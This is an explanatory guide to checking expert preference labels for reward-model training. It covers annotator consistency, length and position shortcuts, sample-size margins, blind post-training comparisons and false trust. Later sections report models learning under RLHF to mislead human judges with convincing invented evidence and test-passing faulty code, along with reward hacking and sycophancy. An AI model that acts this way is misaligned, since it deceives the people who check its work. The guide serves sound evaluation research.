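The repeat test from screening is worth continuing during the real work, with the experts' earlier answers hidden from them. Few projects do this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research report such a check. One practitioner interviewed for the study called the check "low-hanging fruit".

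For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people recruited on Prolific chose between pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 choices and picked the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called an answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance, but the researchers tested their model only on the strong preferences.

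The 68% figure is slightly better than it looks, because a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. About 18% of judgments in the full dataset were ties, so choosing at random would give the same side only about 41% of the time.

If each choice has an 80% chance of reflecting a person's settled preference and there are no ties, two choices by that person on the same pair will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with identical preferences and this much noise would also agree 68% of the time. So if experts match themselves 68% of the time and each other 66%, their disagreement is mostly noise, and the project should check for tired experts or pairs whose options are too similar. If experts match themselves 90% of the time and each other 66%, they probably hold different standards.

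The repeated items should be a random sample. For the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts and agreed far better the second time. Their second scores had a correlation of 0.678, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. Learning may explain the improvement, but so may the choice of texts. The researchers had picked some because the annotators first disagreed widely about them, and extreme disagreements tend to shrink on a second try even without learning.

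Annotators' inconsistencies don't always average out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from two datasets of human feedback, which changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any annotators changes some close votes, so a project that copies this check should also remove the same number at random and compare the results.

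### Predicting the labels without reading the text

A shortcut test checks whether length, formatting and source alone can predict the labels. For each pair, the project records who or what model wrote each response and how the two differ in length and in the number of headings and list items. It then fits the formula that Chatbot Arena uses for style, without the term for model strength, and checks the predictions on prompts left out of the fitting. The data fail the test if these predictions are nearly as accurate as those of a reward model given the full text.

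As with crowd votes, good overall accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose experts chose the longer response in 70% of pairs, so always picking the longer one gives 70% accuracy. A reward model with 74% accuracy beats that baseline, but it could be right on 90% of the pairs where the longer response won and only 37% of those where the shorter one did (0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.37 = 0.74), which is worse than chance on the harder pairs. The project should always report accuracy separately for pairs in which the shorter response won.

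Length and formatting are easy to count, and a model can estimate less obvious features. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) used a model to rate how much each response flattered the user, on a scale from 0 to 10. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts automatically. It found length and formatting shortcuts in RewardBench 2, a public set of preference data, without being told to look for them. In one part of the data, none of 95 candidate features was significant, but this kind of search can't rule out shortcuts it has no way to describe.

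Another version of the test hides most of each response. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on full responses matched human labels 79.1% of the time, while one trained on only the first quarter of each response matched them 75.9% of the time. The gap may be small because responses that start well also tend to end well. But if an expert's objections usually concern something late in a document, such as a missing exception in a contract, a similarly small gap suggests that the labels don't reflect those objections.

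The source of a response can still act as a shortcut when it is hidden from the experts, because they can often guess it. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human-written ones. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the raters of LMCA's philosophical critiques could often tell too. The remedy is to include many pairs in which both responses come from the same source, and to check that the reward model still matches the experts' judgments on those pairs.

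### Swapping the display order

If the project shuffles the order of each pair, experts should choose the left-hand response about half the time. If they choose it 60% of the time over several hundred pairs, they are partly choosing by position. Shuffling matters most for pairs made from edits, because if the edited version always appears on the right, a habit of clicking on the right can't be distinguished from a preference for edits.

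People don't always show this position bias. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read pairs of responses, found no significant preference for either position. It also found that annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed more often, so a project could use that behaviour to flag doubtful pairs.

The check matters more for model graders. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah, 2026) reports that post-training made two families of small models more sensitive to both length and display order when judging short stories. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of research proposals, some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Some of that change was random, because models also changed their answers when asked again in the same order. A fair test therefore compares how much answers change when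 the order is swapped with how much they change when the same order is repeated.

The same repeated items can test both whether order affects ratings and whether an expert is consistent. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) saw some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed, along with a few pairs of identical responses to catch careless work. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. If ratings change in this design, either the delay or the reversed order could be responsible. Reversing only half of the repeated pairs separates the two effects without requiring more ratings.

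### How many pairs a test needs

All of these tests produce percentages, and a percentage from a small sample can mislead. With an accuracy of p on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 60% accuracy on 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24 / 100), or 9.6 percentage points. The true accuracy could plausibly be from about 50% to 70%, so the result barely rules out guessing. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 pairs (n = 1.96² × 0.24 / 0.05²).

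| Independent pairs | Margin of error at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 points |
| 100 | 9.6 points |
| 370 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |
| 2,300 | 2.0 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. At $25 a judgment, 370 pairs cost $9,250 and 2,300 pairs cost $57,500, so few expert projects can afford to measure differences of two points.

Comparing two models takes fewer judgments when both are tested on the same pairs, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose two models differ on 80 of 370 pairs, and one is right on 50 of those and the other on 30. Their accuracy differs by 5.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.7. If each model had been tested on a separate set of 370 pairs, the margin would have been about 7.

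Testing many models also makes the best one look better than it is. Baig and colleagues give margins of error of roughly 10 points for each model on TASTE's 92 pairs, and their best score was 60%. If 19 models had all guessed independently, the best of them would also have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5's 69% on proposals written for different questions is better evidence of skill, though many of those pairs share a proposal.

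### Pairs that share an item

The formula assumes that each pair is a fresh test. If one research proposal appears in ten pairs and a model misreads it, the model may get all ten wrong for the same reason. Ten pairs then provide little more information than one. With m pairs sharing each item, and a correlation of r between the results on any two of them, the number of independent pairs they are worth is roughly:

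effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose 100 pairs are built around ten proposals, ten pairs to each, and the correlation between pairs on the same proposal is 0.3. They give about as much information as 100 / 3.7, or 27, independent pairs, and the margin of error rises from 9.6 points to about 18.

Four proposals appear ten times each in TASTE, so 40 of its 92 pairs contain one of them. When Baig and colleagues left those pairs out, Fable 5's score hardly changed, but Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 56% to 40% because much of it had come from pairs with those four proposals.

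When pairs share items, a project can use resampling to estimate the uncertainty in the accuracy. It draws prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's pairs together, until it has as many prompts as it started with. It then recalculates the accuracy and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval. If pairs for different prompts also share items, the project should draw whole groups of connected pairs instead. Judgments by the same expert are also related, so 1,000 judgments by two experts provide less information about a profession than 1,000 judgments by twenty.

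### Comparing the trained model blind

After training, experts who supplied no labels should compare the new model's responses with the original model's. The prompts must not appear in the training data, and the people who wrote the rubric must not have seen them. The experts shouldn't know which model wrote each response, and they need enough time and the right documents to check the responses. A crowd should judge the same pairs, and the project should report the experts' and the crowd's verdicts separately.

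Here is what such results might look like, with invented numbers and 370 pairs at each stage.

| Training step | Crowd prefers the trained model | Experts prefer it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 57% | 1 point |
| 200 | 66% | 60% | 6 points |
| 300 | 72% | 53% | 19 points |

The margin of error on each gap is about 7 points, so the gap at step 200 could be chance, but the one at step 300 could not. A gap that widens during training suggests that the model is learning to please the crowd rather than to do the task well, whereas a steady gap would suggest that the two groups have different tastes. The project should go back to the version from step 200 and ask the experts what is wrong with the responses that only the crowd liked. OpenAI had a similar warning before it launched the GPT-4o update.

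An even result needs to be checked as carefully as a win. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), experts compared a trained model's proposals with ones taken from published papers, and the model had 25 wins, 10 ties and 25 losses. The study calls the model competitive with people, but the three judges were unanimous on only 5–12% of pairs. Three people choosing at random among win, tie and loss would be unanimous 11% of the time. The even result may therefore mean that the proposals were equally good or that the judges couldn't tell them apart. Adding some pairs with a known difference in quality would help to separate these explanations.

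If experts can determine which responses are wrong, the project can also measure what *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If people accept 80 answers and 20 of those are wrong, false trust is 25%. A rise during training is a bad sign even if people are happier with the model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but the model also made more unverified and misleading claims.

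### Judges who approved more wrong answers

The best-known experiment on this danger used models that are now very old. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge whether the answers and programs were correct. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes for each question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.

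These people didn't supply the training reward. For the questions, it came from a reward model trained either on earlier human judgments of similar arguments or on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the model was rewarded when its code passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how people in a pilot had checked code. The table shows how often the timed judges approved a wrong answer, counting only items the model got wrong both before and after training.

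| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval also rose, by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed. The judges spent as long on the trained models' answers as on the original models' answers, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the judges wrote.

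Later work has weakened this result considerably. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the study's code and found that the training had cut the stories from thousands of tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model didn't see the story at all and could only judge whether an argument sounded right.

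They repeated the training with Arena votes, a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming task, where the training had also truncated about a third of the prompts.

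In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defended the set-up, saying that such cuts are common in practice and that hiding the story imitated people who have no time to check a long text. That situation is reasonable to study, but their paper had presented the set-up as standard practice and hadn't mentioned the missing text. The experiment is best read as showing what can happen when neither the model nor the reward has access to the facts.

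Expert projects can easily end up in that position. A lawyer who rates a memo without the case file can judge only whether it sounds right. Before training, someone should read a few dozen inputs exactly as the model and the grader receive them, and count how often the model gives each answer. In the question task, a count would have shown that the starting model answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

In a newer experiment, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used short texts that people could read in full. For *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, they trained models to point out features that would help people decide whether a person or an AI had written a text. One model learned from 18,891 human preferences between two explanations. Another learned from about 21,000 actual decisions and was rewarded for explanations likely to lead people to the right answer.

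The researchers then randomly assigned 1,277 people to see different kinds of explanation or none. People without explanations were right 50.2% of the time. Accuracy was between 51% and 55% with explanations trained on preferences, and 63.8% with those trained on decisions. On AI-written texts, the preference-trained explanations did not improve accuracy. The model trained on decisions was likely to do best because the test measured decisions. The more useful finding is that nearly 19,000 preferences produced so little practical benefit. When a judgment leads to a decision that can be checked, a project should test that decision as well as people's opinion of the response.

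### Tracing a symptom to its cause

| Symptom | Likely causes | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out experts agree with one another but not with the labels | Annotators share a bias, or all trained in one school | Choice and screening of annotators |
| Held-out experts don't agree with one another | Responses too similar, missing facts, or real differences of view | Choice of items, then discussion among experts |
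| Experts reverse their own earlier choices | Tiredness, tight time limits, or criteria that have drifted | Working conditions and rubric versions |
| Length, format or source predicts the labels almost as well as the full text | Quick reading, or good and bad responses from different sources | Selection of pairs |
| One display position wins too often | Fixed order or careless clicking | Interface and screening |
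| A few items decide the result | The same prompts or responses recur in many pairs | Sampling of items |
| The reward rises but held-out experts see no improvement | The model is exploiting the rubric or the grader | Reward design and when to stop training |
| The crowd's approval rises while the experts' falls | The reward favours what pleases, or judges can't check the facts | Whose judgment to learn, and what the judges get to see |
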